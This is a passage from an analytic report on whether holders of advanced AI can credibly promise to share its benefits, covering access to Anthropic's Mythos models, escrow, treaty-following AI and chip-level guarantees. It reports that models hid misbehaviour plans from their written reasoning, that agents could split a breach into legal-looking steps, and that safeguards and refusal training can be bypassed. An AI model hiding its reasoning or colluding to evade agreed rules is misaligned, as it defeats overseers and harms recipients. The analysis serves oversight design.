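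Four cases are weak evidence. The flu framework's yearly payments may have arrived because they are so small; the climate pledge was about 3,500 times as large. The Tarapur reactors needed fuel when several countries could make it. The cases are also well known, and people tend to remember promises that caused a dispute. Wiaterek and Snoeij consider the wider history of benefit-sharing mixed. They add the example of space exploration, which the United Nations called on to benefit all humankind, but poorer countries have gained much less from it than the major powers.

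The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, although no European country could have forced it to pay. It did so because it wanted trading partners and allies against the Soviet Union. This supports the idea that promises made for strategic reasons can be reliable for as long as the giver needs the recipient.

None of the states that made these promises became powerful enough to ignore everyone else, yet some still delivered late, or in a form worth less than it looked. These cases are weak evidence about how an actor with a decisive lead in AI would behave, but they don't suggest it would do better.

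### Who got access to Mythos Preview

Access to an AI model can change quickly when the company that holds it and that company's government decide who gets it, as one release in 2026 shows. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the company would not release the model to everyone. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partner organisations, all based in the United States, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

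Anthropic had good reasons to be careful, because criminals could have used the same abilities. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, a small group of unauthorised users got past Anthropic's controls and accessed the model on the day of the announcement.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, received the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in April. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* described it as the only organisation outside the United States with access at the time. Whether other governments would get access later depended on Anthropic.

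Anthropic soon wanted to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that the White House opposed this because it feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new users. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It covered about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, healthcare and communications.

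Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen of the countries, all friendly to the United States. The list includes India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and several European countries, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it intended to reach much further.

People in other countries could still benefit. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a repair to widely used software protects phones in Lagos as well as in London. Anthropic can't withdraw that protection. But a Nigerian bank could use the model to check its own systems only if Anthropic chose to give it access.

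On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5 for the general public. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials acted after another company claimed it could get around the safeguards on Mythos. The government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic hadn't agreed.

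The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that evening. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had been shown were minor and that other public models could find them too. It supported the government's right to block unsafe releases but thought the process should be transparent and set out in law.

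Some early users, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access, and its headline described them as American.

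Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that, by July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader shift of questions about access out of open politics and into national security.

The UK institute's early access did not guarantee later access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched the model to approved partners on 1 September without first letting the institute test it, although similar American organisations had been given access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautions that this may have been a single decision and not a new policy, and notes that the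 institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But even Britain, one of America's closest allies, seems to have had no right to insist on testing the model.

In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with a programme of three access levels that security teams can apply for, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. Outsiders now have a clearer way to ask for access, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

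The cut-off broke no benefit-sharing promise, because Anthropic had never promised foreign governments permanent access. If it had, it could not have kept that promise in June without breaking American law. But the cut-off may hurt the credibility of American promises for longer than the restrictions lasted. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that it could teach foreign governments and companies not to build their future on American AI. A government that has learned that lesson will probably want more than an American promise of access before it closes its own AI programme.

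## Commitments built into escrow, hardware and AI systems

A government that doubts another country's promise could ask for a safeguard that works even if that country no longer wants to keep its promise, such as a deposit the doubting government can seize or an AI system that won't help break the agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest study such safeguards for an American promise not to *trample* rivals, their term for using powerful AI to threaten another state's survival.

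A state can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but a promise to pay requires action, so a lock that blocks an attack can't make a payment. Promises to pay are otherwise easier to secure. Recipients soon notice when money doesn't arrive, and a missed payment can be made up later, whereas nobody can compensate a country that an attack has destroyed. The reasoning about cheats also applies to promises to pay, because a state that plans to attack and a company that plans to keep the money both want people to trust them until they are strong enough to break their promises.

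### Which signals a cheat would copy

Patell and Guest model two states, A and B. A will soon be strong enough to overpower B. An aggressive A would gain V, say 50, by doing so, while a restrained A would gain nothing. B can't tell which kind of state it faces. A sends a signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to attack while it still can. If B attacks, each side would lose c, say 10. If B holds back, A becomes stronger and chooses whether to overpower B.

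| A's signal | When A bears the cost | Aggressive A's result if it tramples B | Its result if it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public vow, with a penalty of 20 | Only if it breaks its word | 30 | 0 |
| Public vow, with a penalty of 60 | Only if it breaks its word | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk cost of 10 | Now, whatever it does later | 40 | −10 |
| Instalment cost of 10 | Later, whatever it does | 40 | −10 |
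| Deposit of 60 | Now, but A gets it back if it keeps its word | −10 | 0 |

**Tying hands** means arranging a penalty that a state suffers only if it breaks its word, such as the anger of voters and allies after a public vow. An aggressive A would make the same vow as a restrained one, because the alternative is war, so the vow doesn't show B what A's motives are. But if the penalty is at least V, B doesn't need to know them, because even an aggressive A would keep its word. A penalty that large is hard to find, especially as voters may not mind a broken promise to foreigners.

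**Sunk costs** are expenses that a state can't recover whatever it does later. A restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would spend up to 60, because a successful deception turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 50. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive A would therefore already have deterred the restrained one.

Suppose two companies each promise a town a tenth of their profits in return for land, but only one intends to pay. Both would get the land, but the dishonest company would keep all its profits, so it could afford to spend at least as much as the honest one on ceremonies and advertising. The town should therefore give little weight to expensive gestures unless the money goes to the town.

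**Instalment costs**, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, continue into the future. Like sunk costs, they fail because A pays them whether or not it tramples B.

**Reducible costs** are expenses that a state can recover later by acting in a certain way. Bomb shelters, the usual example, cost money now but save lives in a war, so building them suggests that a government is willing to fight. Patell and Guest reverse this by having the state recover its money through restraint, as with the deposit in the table.

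**Foreclosure guarantees** go further by removing the option of trampling. An aggressive A would accept even a real guarantee to avoid war, since getting nothing is better than losing 10. But it would much prefer a fake one, so B has to be able to tell the difference.

In one version of the model, an aggressive A reveals itself by refusing to make a binding commitment. If it fears that B will catch up and threaten it later, it may prefer to fight now. With these numbers, that happens if it values the danger at 10 or more and the penalty is at least 60. Refusal probably reveals more in benefit-sharing, because a company that turns down a binding contract doesn't start a war and loses only the land or goodwill it wanted, which may be worth less than the payments. But an honest company that is short of cash might also refuse a large deposit.

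### Measures that need no new technology

Patell and Guest would begin by combining several weaker measures. American diplomats could repeat their assurances, although these are easy to give. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, and insist on a say before any first strike.

The wording of such laws would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. A benefit-sharing contract could have a similar gap. If it based payments on a company's sales, the company could owe very little by using the enormous wealth its AI systems produced instead of selling it.

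These measures probably wouldn't reassure a rival that was sure the United States both could and wanted to trample it. Patell and Guest think the measures might be enough for a rival that was unsure of either point.

### How large a deposit would have to be

In an *escrow* arrangement, an independent third party keeps an asset and returns it only if the owner meets agreed conditions. Suppose the holder in the repeated game has no goodwill, owes 10% of its income and values next year's dollar at 90 cents. Its deposit must be worth at least what it would save by never paying again, minus the losses outsiders would impose on it if it stopped.

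| Yearly income | Yearly bill | Yearly loss outsiders can impose | Saved by never paying again | Total loss from outsiders | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 180 | None |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 45 | 955 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 45 | 9,955 |

The holder has to make the deposit before the power shift, while it still earns 100 a year, so a deposit of 955 would be more than nine years of income. But if its income later reached 10,000 a year, the holder could forfeit the whole deposit and recover the loss by skipping one year's payment.

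Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could increase as the economy grows. That helps only if the holder keeps adding to it, and a holder that refuses loses at most what it has already deposited. They also suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States could deposit the original Declaration of Independence, for example, though Congress probably wouldn't agree.

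In the middle row, the deposit is almost as large as the full value of the payments it protects. If a holder can afford to part with that much, recipients might reasonably ask for the money outright. Escrow makes more sense when the holder can keep using the asset while someone else has custody of it.

Patell and Guest think AI chips might work as the deposit. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and run them over the internet. The host could seize them if the United States broke its promise, as with the overseas data centres in Bostrom's plan. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, which avoids having to choose a date for returning them. If a cash deposit were due back after ten years, a country that meant to cheat could wait for the money and break its promise the next day. Another option is to return the deposit some years after AI reaches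 an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up.

The host would have to be able to resist the depositor, because a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take its chips back by force. If the host destroyed the chips as soon as an attack began, the attacker would need to strike the host and the victim at the same time, which is harder. For benefit-sharing, destroying the chips would punish the depositor but leave the recipients with nothing, so it would be better for the host to run or sell the chips for the recipients' benefit. A dishonest host could also invent a breach to keep the chips, or take a bribe to ignore a real one.

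### Weapons and assets that lock themselves

Patell and Guest discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such weapons would have to make up much of a country's arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the limits. The weapon would also have to detect an attack. Its owner might fake one to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A geographical limit is easier to build because the weapon only has to determine its own location.

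Under *automatic degradation*, by contrast, the owner's assets lock or break when there is evidence that the owner broke its word. For instance, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres after an American first strike.

This device seems to suit payments better than restraint, because a missed payment is much easier to recognise than a first strike. A bank can confirm within a day whether money has arrived. But a clerical error could also stop a payment, so the contract would need a grace period before it shut down computers that hospitals might rely on.

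The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism for bringing back United Nations sanctions. Once a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned in September 2025 after a complaint by Britain, France and Germany, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The penalty was formally automatic, but governments still had to apply it.

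### Writing the promise into AI systems

Developers write a *model specification*, or model spec, to describe how they want an AI system to behave, then train the system to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest that American model specs could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. This rule would signal good intentions even if officials could get around it. It would be more awkward to abandon if there were public procedures for changing the spec and an audit whenever someone removed the rule. If every American system reliably refused to help with trampling, the United States would have a foreclosure guarantee.

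*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions except when doing so would break a particular treaty. The idea comes from work on law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Before acting, the agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for parts of the treaty that might apply, compare possible readings, and check the rulings of any tribunal if the text was unclear. It would refuse to act if the risk of a breach was above an agreed level.

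Maas and Olasunkanmi have benefit-sharing partly in mind, and they think their approach might make commitments to share nearly irrevocable.

Refusal alone seems unlikely to achieve that. If nobody tells an agent to send the money, it has nothing to refuse, and the money stays where it is. Maas and Olasunkanmi say treaties could compel agents as well as constrain them, but the procedure they describe ends with the agent either refusing an action or going ahead with it.

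A treaty could get around this by turning the duty to pay into a ban on certain actions. While a payment was overdue, the holder's agents might have to refuse to approve dividends, order chips or start new training runs. The holder would then have to pay or do that work without them. This penalty would be severe for a holder whose AI systems did nearly everything, the kind that outsiders would find hardest to punish. But a holder could largely avoid the penalty by keeping a second set of agents without the rule.

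Another approach is to put an AI system in charge of the money. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than those run by people. People forget, die and change their minds, but an AI-run institution could store its goals digitally and compare many copies to correct errors. It could consult an unchanged copy of the original system when a new question came up. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if the world's dominant powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

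An AI trustee of this kind could make payments itself and keep making them after a new president took office. But it could pay only from assets it controlled. If it only had access to the holder's bank account, the holder could leave the account empty. If it had enough force to collect what the holder owed, it would be the most powerful party in the arrangement, and both sides would have to trust it.

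### Whether the AI would follow the rule

AI systems were already fairly good at legal argument in 2025. That year, someone anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup international law competition. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, the judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. However, an agent can understand a treaty without following it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the idea of treaty-following AI assumes an agent can consider whether an action is legal and refuse it if it isn't.

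An AI agent's written reasoning may differ from what produced its decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe training that penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models then learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning. They also warn that agents tend to agree with the people they work for, and might choose strained readings of a treaty that suit their own government.

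A promise to share profits leaves an agent plenty of room for strained readings. The agent could choose the lowest defensible definition of profit, as a company's lawyer might. Several agents could also split a breach into parts that each looked legal. One might move a patent to a subsidiary, a second might undervalue it, and a third might honestly report the low profits that resulted. A promise to pay a fixed sum would leave much less to interpret.

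Outsiders could also try to change how agents read a treaty. A network of pro-Russian websites and accounts published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33% of the time. A holder could similarly flood the internet with false evidence that everyone accepted smaller payments as full compliance. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest limiting agents to authenticated records, which would probably stop the crudest attempts.

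### Chips that enforce agreed limits

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would use an extra processor on each AI chip to check that the chip followed agreed rules, with a tamper-resistant casing to protect it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could trust such a chip. One option is for each bloc to make its own version of the processor, with the chip locking if their outputs differ. Neither side could then evade the rules through a secret flaw in its own part. The duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10%.

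Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest picking one in every thousand finished devices at random and testing it in great detail. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. With 100 tampered devices, the chance falls to about 10%. This protects fairly well against a secret attempt to train a large model, which needs many chips, but much less well against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

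A chip can limit computing but can't detect whether someone has sent money to Nigeria. It might still help with sharing by reserving a fixed part of its time for recipients' work, which would make computing power itself the benefit, or by running only with a licence that the chip's holder renewed by paying. Aarne and Petrie warn that deliberate flaws in a licensing system could let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways, so the holder would have good reason to worry about such a licence.

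The technology is also unfinished. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges significant technical challenges, though it says even partial versions would be useful. It estimated in 2025 that development might take several more years, so a holder that gained a large lead before the technology was ready would need another way to make its promises credible.

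### What outsiders would have to check

A safeguard reassures people only if they can check it, however well it works. Drawing on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), Patell and Guest write that rivals would need to know both that the AI systems they can see are safe and that there are no powerful systems they can't see.

Checking the known systems is difficult partly because developers want to protect their secrets. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use was still the approved one. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking the agents at random intervals by comparing their legal judgements with those of an independent, certified AI.

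Ruling out secret systems is harder, because it may mean tracking most of a country's computing power. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for it. But a state that stopped using a forbidden model could still use what the model had invented, such as weapons.

Recipients who can see that their money has arrived would still have reason to worry about secret AI systems. Such a system could earn profits that never appear in the accounts, do work that the approved agents refuse to do, or help the holder take back a deposit.

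### Successor systems and permanent rules

AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation of AI, so a promise built into one model may disappear in the next. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to help create a successor that lacks the same rule. The refusal would have to work in every generation. If each generation had a 3% chance of losing the rule, the rule would have only about a 40% chance of lasting thirty generations.

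A rule that did survive could be dangerous, because this design deliberately makes part of an AI system's behaviour hard to change, and developers want to be able to correct a system that turns out to have harmful goals. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could permanently fix a badly chosen or malicious principle in place. A state that can make an unbreakable promise to pay can also use that ability to threaten an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI agents that can bind themselves.

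Even a generous payment rule could go wrong if nobody could change it. Inflation might make a fixed $1,500 a year worthless. Payments to a government might continue after a dictator seized power, and a list of eligible people might leave out some whose need nobody had foreseen.

Maas and Olasunkanmi would let a tribunal update how agents interpret the treaty, so that the agents aren't tied permanently to one text. But a holder could then pressure the tribunal or influence who sat on it. Requiring the recipients' consent to any change would protect them better, though a poor country might agree to a bad change under threat. Aarne and Petrie's options for chips include rule updates that expire and a set of basic rules to fall back on. If the duty to pay were in one of these updates, both sides could correct it at renewal, but the holder could escape it by waiting for the update to expire.

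## Enforcement power in the hands of recipients

When a holder stops paying, a judge, an attorney general or a friendly government may decide that the matter isn't worth fighting over, because the lost money was owed to the recipients and not to them. This is the main reason for giving recipients *enforcement power*, meaning their own ability to hurt a holder that breaks its word or to take what it owes.

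The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Without goodwill, a holder keeps paying only while stopping would cost it more, as in the repeated game.
- Goodwill may not survive a change of aims.
- The outsiders who could punish a breach may become weaker than the holder, or come to depend on it.
- Recipients will still want the money, so they will punish a breach if they can.
- Benefits are therefore safest when recipients have power of their own.

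Someone who expects courts and governments to stay strong can reject the third premise. The "if they can" in the fourth premise is a harder problem, because whatever makes a holder stronger than the courts may well make it stronger than the recipients too. The argument therefore works only if recipients have kinds of power that they would keep after the power shift. It also doesn't show that recipients need decision rights over AI, since the power to enforce a payment can be much narrower.

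### Why elites gave away the vote

The argument comes mainly from a theory about the history of democracy. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, when those voters were likely to tax them. They answer that the elites feared revolution and couldn't prevent it by promising to share their wealth, because nobody would have believed them.

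In the model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor can revolt, but a revolt is worth attempting only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth. Each year, both sides first see whether it is such a year. The rich then choose to share nothing, pay the poor out of taxes, or give them the vote. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate. Taxes have a ceiling, because above a certain rate people would switch to work that the state can't tax.

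Suppose 20 rich people earn $300 a year each and 80 poor people earn $50. The highest workable tax is 40%. If the state shares the revenue equally among all 100 people, each poor person ends up with $70 and each rich person with $220. A revolt would destroy 52% of the wealth, leaving each poor person with $60 a year from then on and the rich with nothing.

Suppose a revolt is possible in one year out of twenty, and everyone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. In a dangerous year, the rich could offer to bring every poor person up to $70. But the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes, so the offer is worth only as much to them as a steady income of about $53, and they would do better by revolting. Even if they expected to get the vote in the next dangerous year, waiting would be worth only about $58, which is still too little. Having the vote now is worth $70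 every year, because the poor no longer rely on anyone's promise. The rich therefore grant the vote, which leaves them with $220 a year, whereas a revolt would leave them with nothing.

A stronger opposition may be less likely to get the vote. If the poor could revolt in 60% of years, payments in those years alone would be worth up to about $63, and the rich could keep power by paying whenever revolt was possible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the best-organised workers' movement in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

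The model also shows how sensitive the outcome is to the cost of a revolt. The table returns to one dangerous year in twenty.

| Share of wealth that would survive a revolt | What each poor person would get by revolting | What the rich do |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | $60.00 | Give up the vote |
| 42% | $52.50 | Pay, but only in dangerous years |
| 39% | $48.75 | Pay nothing |

With these numbers, a drop of nine percentage points takes the poor from winning the vote to getting nothing. If AI-run police made revolts costlier or less likely to succeed, an elite could stop sharing well before revolt became impossible.

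British history fits the theory fairly well. Prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, after two decades of riots, and said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Crowds rioted in Hyde Park in 1866, and the next year Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, and school enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

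Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations, such as parties wanting new supporters, but the Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform lost the next election. They accept that changing values better explain why women got the vote. *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) suggests that much of the elite wanted reform for its own benefit, because politicians who faced more voters would spend less on favours and more on public goods. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that investors demanded a smaller premium for holding British government debt as reform advanced, apparently because they expected it to make the country more stable. So a powerful group can have reasons besides fear to share power, which is mildly encouraging for recipients who pose no threat.

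The model assumes that elites can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties, but their own historical account includes an exception. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. The vote was itself a promise that needed some means of enforcement.

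### When nobody needs the recipients

People have usually had power beyond their votes, because the economy and the state depend on their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions serving people. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and if they treat the public too badly, the police and the army may refuse orders.

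If AI replaces most human labour, a state's reasons to look after its people could fade even if no one seizes power. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If its army were automated, it would no longer risk soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd out of sympathy. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

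In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but lose influence over the economy that pays for it. A benefit-sharing scheme could likewise look successful, making payments for twenty years while the recipients lose every means of enforcing them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this danger to the "resource curse" of states that live off oil or minerals. Such states can fund themselves without a productive population, and they often do less for ordinary people than states with more varied economies. Governments and companies that earned their income from AI would have similar incentives.

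Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a well-established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its citizens still control the proceeds. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but give far less to migrant workers, who outnumber citizens in several of these countries. Oil income seems to let a government choose whom to look after. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers can use it to keep the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

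*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That may not hold, because people who saw they were losing influence might use what they had left to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult because companies could spend their growing profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and countries that held back would fall behind others.

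The disagreement affects which remedies make sense. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine support stronger democratic institutions but argue that these won't be stable on their own. They also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. By their reasoning, a right to payment is safer when those who control AI still need the recipients' work or property. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

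### Living at another's pleasure

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends an idea of freedom as *non-domination*, on which people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Pettit would likewise see a wrong in payments that arrived on time for a century if the holder could have stopped them whenever it liked.

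Pettit's example in *Just Freedom* (2014) is Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly anything she wants. But the law and customs of the time would let him stop her, so she has to keep him happy. Similarly, a family that lived on a company's payments might avoid criticising the company, and a government that relied on such payments might vote with the company's home country at the United Nations.

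This complaint is separate from the question of whether the holder will pay. Better evidence of the holder's generosity would give the family more reason to count on the income, but they would still depend on the holder's goodwill. Enforcement power could help with both problems, though a family that could enforce its payments might still depend on that goodwill in other ways.

Some people would reasonably accept that dependence to escape poverty. Poor families already depend on landlords, employers and moneylenders, and a steady income would let them stop depending on the worst of these. Pettit has defended a basic income for similar reasons, but he wants people to have it as a right.

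### What happened when a king's lenders gained power

England is a famous case of people gaining power over a ruler who owed them money. In 1617 King James I forced London's wealthy citizens to lend him nearly £100,000 for a year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest, then kept making them renew the loan without paying any more interest. They got their money back in 1628, after his death. In 1672 his grandson Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

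In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the resulting settlement made royal promises believable. The king now needed Parliament's consent for new taxes and for changes to the terms of loans, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so its threat to remove another was credible. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731.

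One reason for doubt is that British rates stayed high and volatile for nearly four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars, as Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*. They also found that British rates moved together with Dutch rates. Britain borrowed at rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property less. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, cites earlier work by Gregory Clark that found the revolution had no significant effect on the return on capital.

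Cox (2012) replies in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that interest rates are the wrong measure of lenders' trust. Charging a distrusted king more gives him a stronger reason to default, so lenders mainly protect themselves by lending less and for shorter periods. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and £29.6 million by 1715. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing changed, although war with France also gave the government much more reason to borrow.

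Recipients of AI benefits can learn most from Cox's account of how the change worked. Parliament had already declared its rights in 1628, but kings had found ways around them. James II later rewrote the charters of many towns so that their voters would elect his supporters. Of the 104 members of Parliament from towns with new charters, only one belonged to the opposition. The right to elect members still existed, but it no longer checked the king.

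After 1688 Parliament kept the king short of money. James II had received most of his taxes for life. William got the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox estimates that the taxes Parliament could end, discounted for the delay in ending them, rose from 7% of the Crown's income under James to 69% under William and Mary. The king lost this money unless Parliament renewed the taxes, so he had to keep bargaining with it.

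A recipient country could lease land and electricity to an AI company for one year at a time and renew the lease only after receiving payment. The company would then need the country's agreement every year, so the country wouldn't have to start a lawsuit or a confrontation to be heard.

But the king needed Parliament's money, while an AI company with enormous profits would not need money from the people it had promised to pay. It would be more like the kings of Castile, who got part of their income from silver and gold mines in the Americas.

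The settlement also mainly protected people who were already rich. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) describes research on who gains and who loses when a state repays its debts, including the view that governments led by merchants found it easier to borrow. Parliament represented people who lent to the government, while most taxpayers couldn't vote. If a few large recipients held all the enforcement power in a benefit-sharing scheme, they might protect their own payments and neglect everyone else's.

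### What voters got after they gained the vote

Voting reforms allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare places that changed with places that didn't. American states gave women the vote at different times. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) found that legislators changed how they voted almost immediately afterwards. According to *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world*, local spending on public health rose by about 35% and helped pay for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year.

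The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the literacy tests that seven southern states had used mainly to stop Black citizens from voting. Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, compared counties with the same share of Black residents in southern states with and without these tests. Before the Act, voter turnout and state funding had followed similar trends in the two groups. Over the next decade and a half, state funding per person grew by 12.4% more in the average county of the former literacy-test states. Most of this kind of funding went to education.

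The increase came long before many Black candidates won office, so existing politicians seem to have responded to their new voters. The county data don't show whether the money reached Black residents in particular. The new voters also had outside help from Congress, which had imposed the change, and from the Justice Department, which had to approve later changes to election rules in those states. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula used to decide which places needed approval.

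Thomas Fujiwara's 2015 study of Brazil, *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, comes closest to an experiment. Brazilians with little schooling often spoiled their paper ballots by mistake. In 1998 the government gave electronic voting machines only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold and found that the machines turned more than a tenth of all votes from invalid to valid. He then compared states where different shares of voters had the machines. States where more people could cast a valid vote shifted spending towards health care, and fewer mothers with little education there had underweight babies.

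Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. After allowing for differences such as income and the age of the population, it found that democracies spent about as much on education, pensions and other social programmes as other states, but dictatorships were more likely to torture people and censor the press.

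These findings can all be true. The three reforms changed who could vote in places that already held competitive elections, and politicians moved money towards the new voters. That could happen even if total spending didn't depend much on whether a country held elections. Some dictators also spend heavily to prevent unrest, as the rich minority in Acemoglu and Robinson's model does when revolt is a frequent threat. Mulligan and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the vote than to relying on enforcement power in general. Having the vote also didn't prevent Alaskans' governor from halving their dividend.

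The evidence suggests that politicians treat people better when those people can make them worse off. Every case involved a government that still needed taxes, soldiers or votes, so none shows how whoever controls AI would behave if they needed none of these.

### Powers short of a vote

Few holders of advanced AI would give outsiders a full vote over it, but recipients may not need one to protect a payment. The table compares four narrower powers.

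| Power | What a holder risks by not paying | Main drawback | After a large AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | A court order to pay | Conflicting lawsuits | Works only while courts can enforce their orders |
| Veto over changes to the payment | Nothing, unless the veto also covers something the holder wants | Delay and hold-up | Works only while the holder respects the rules |
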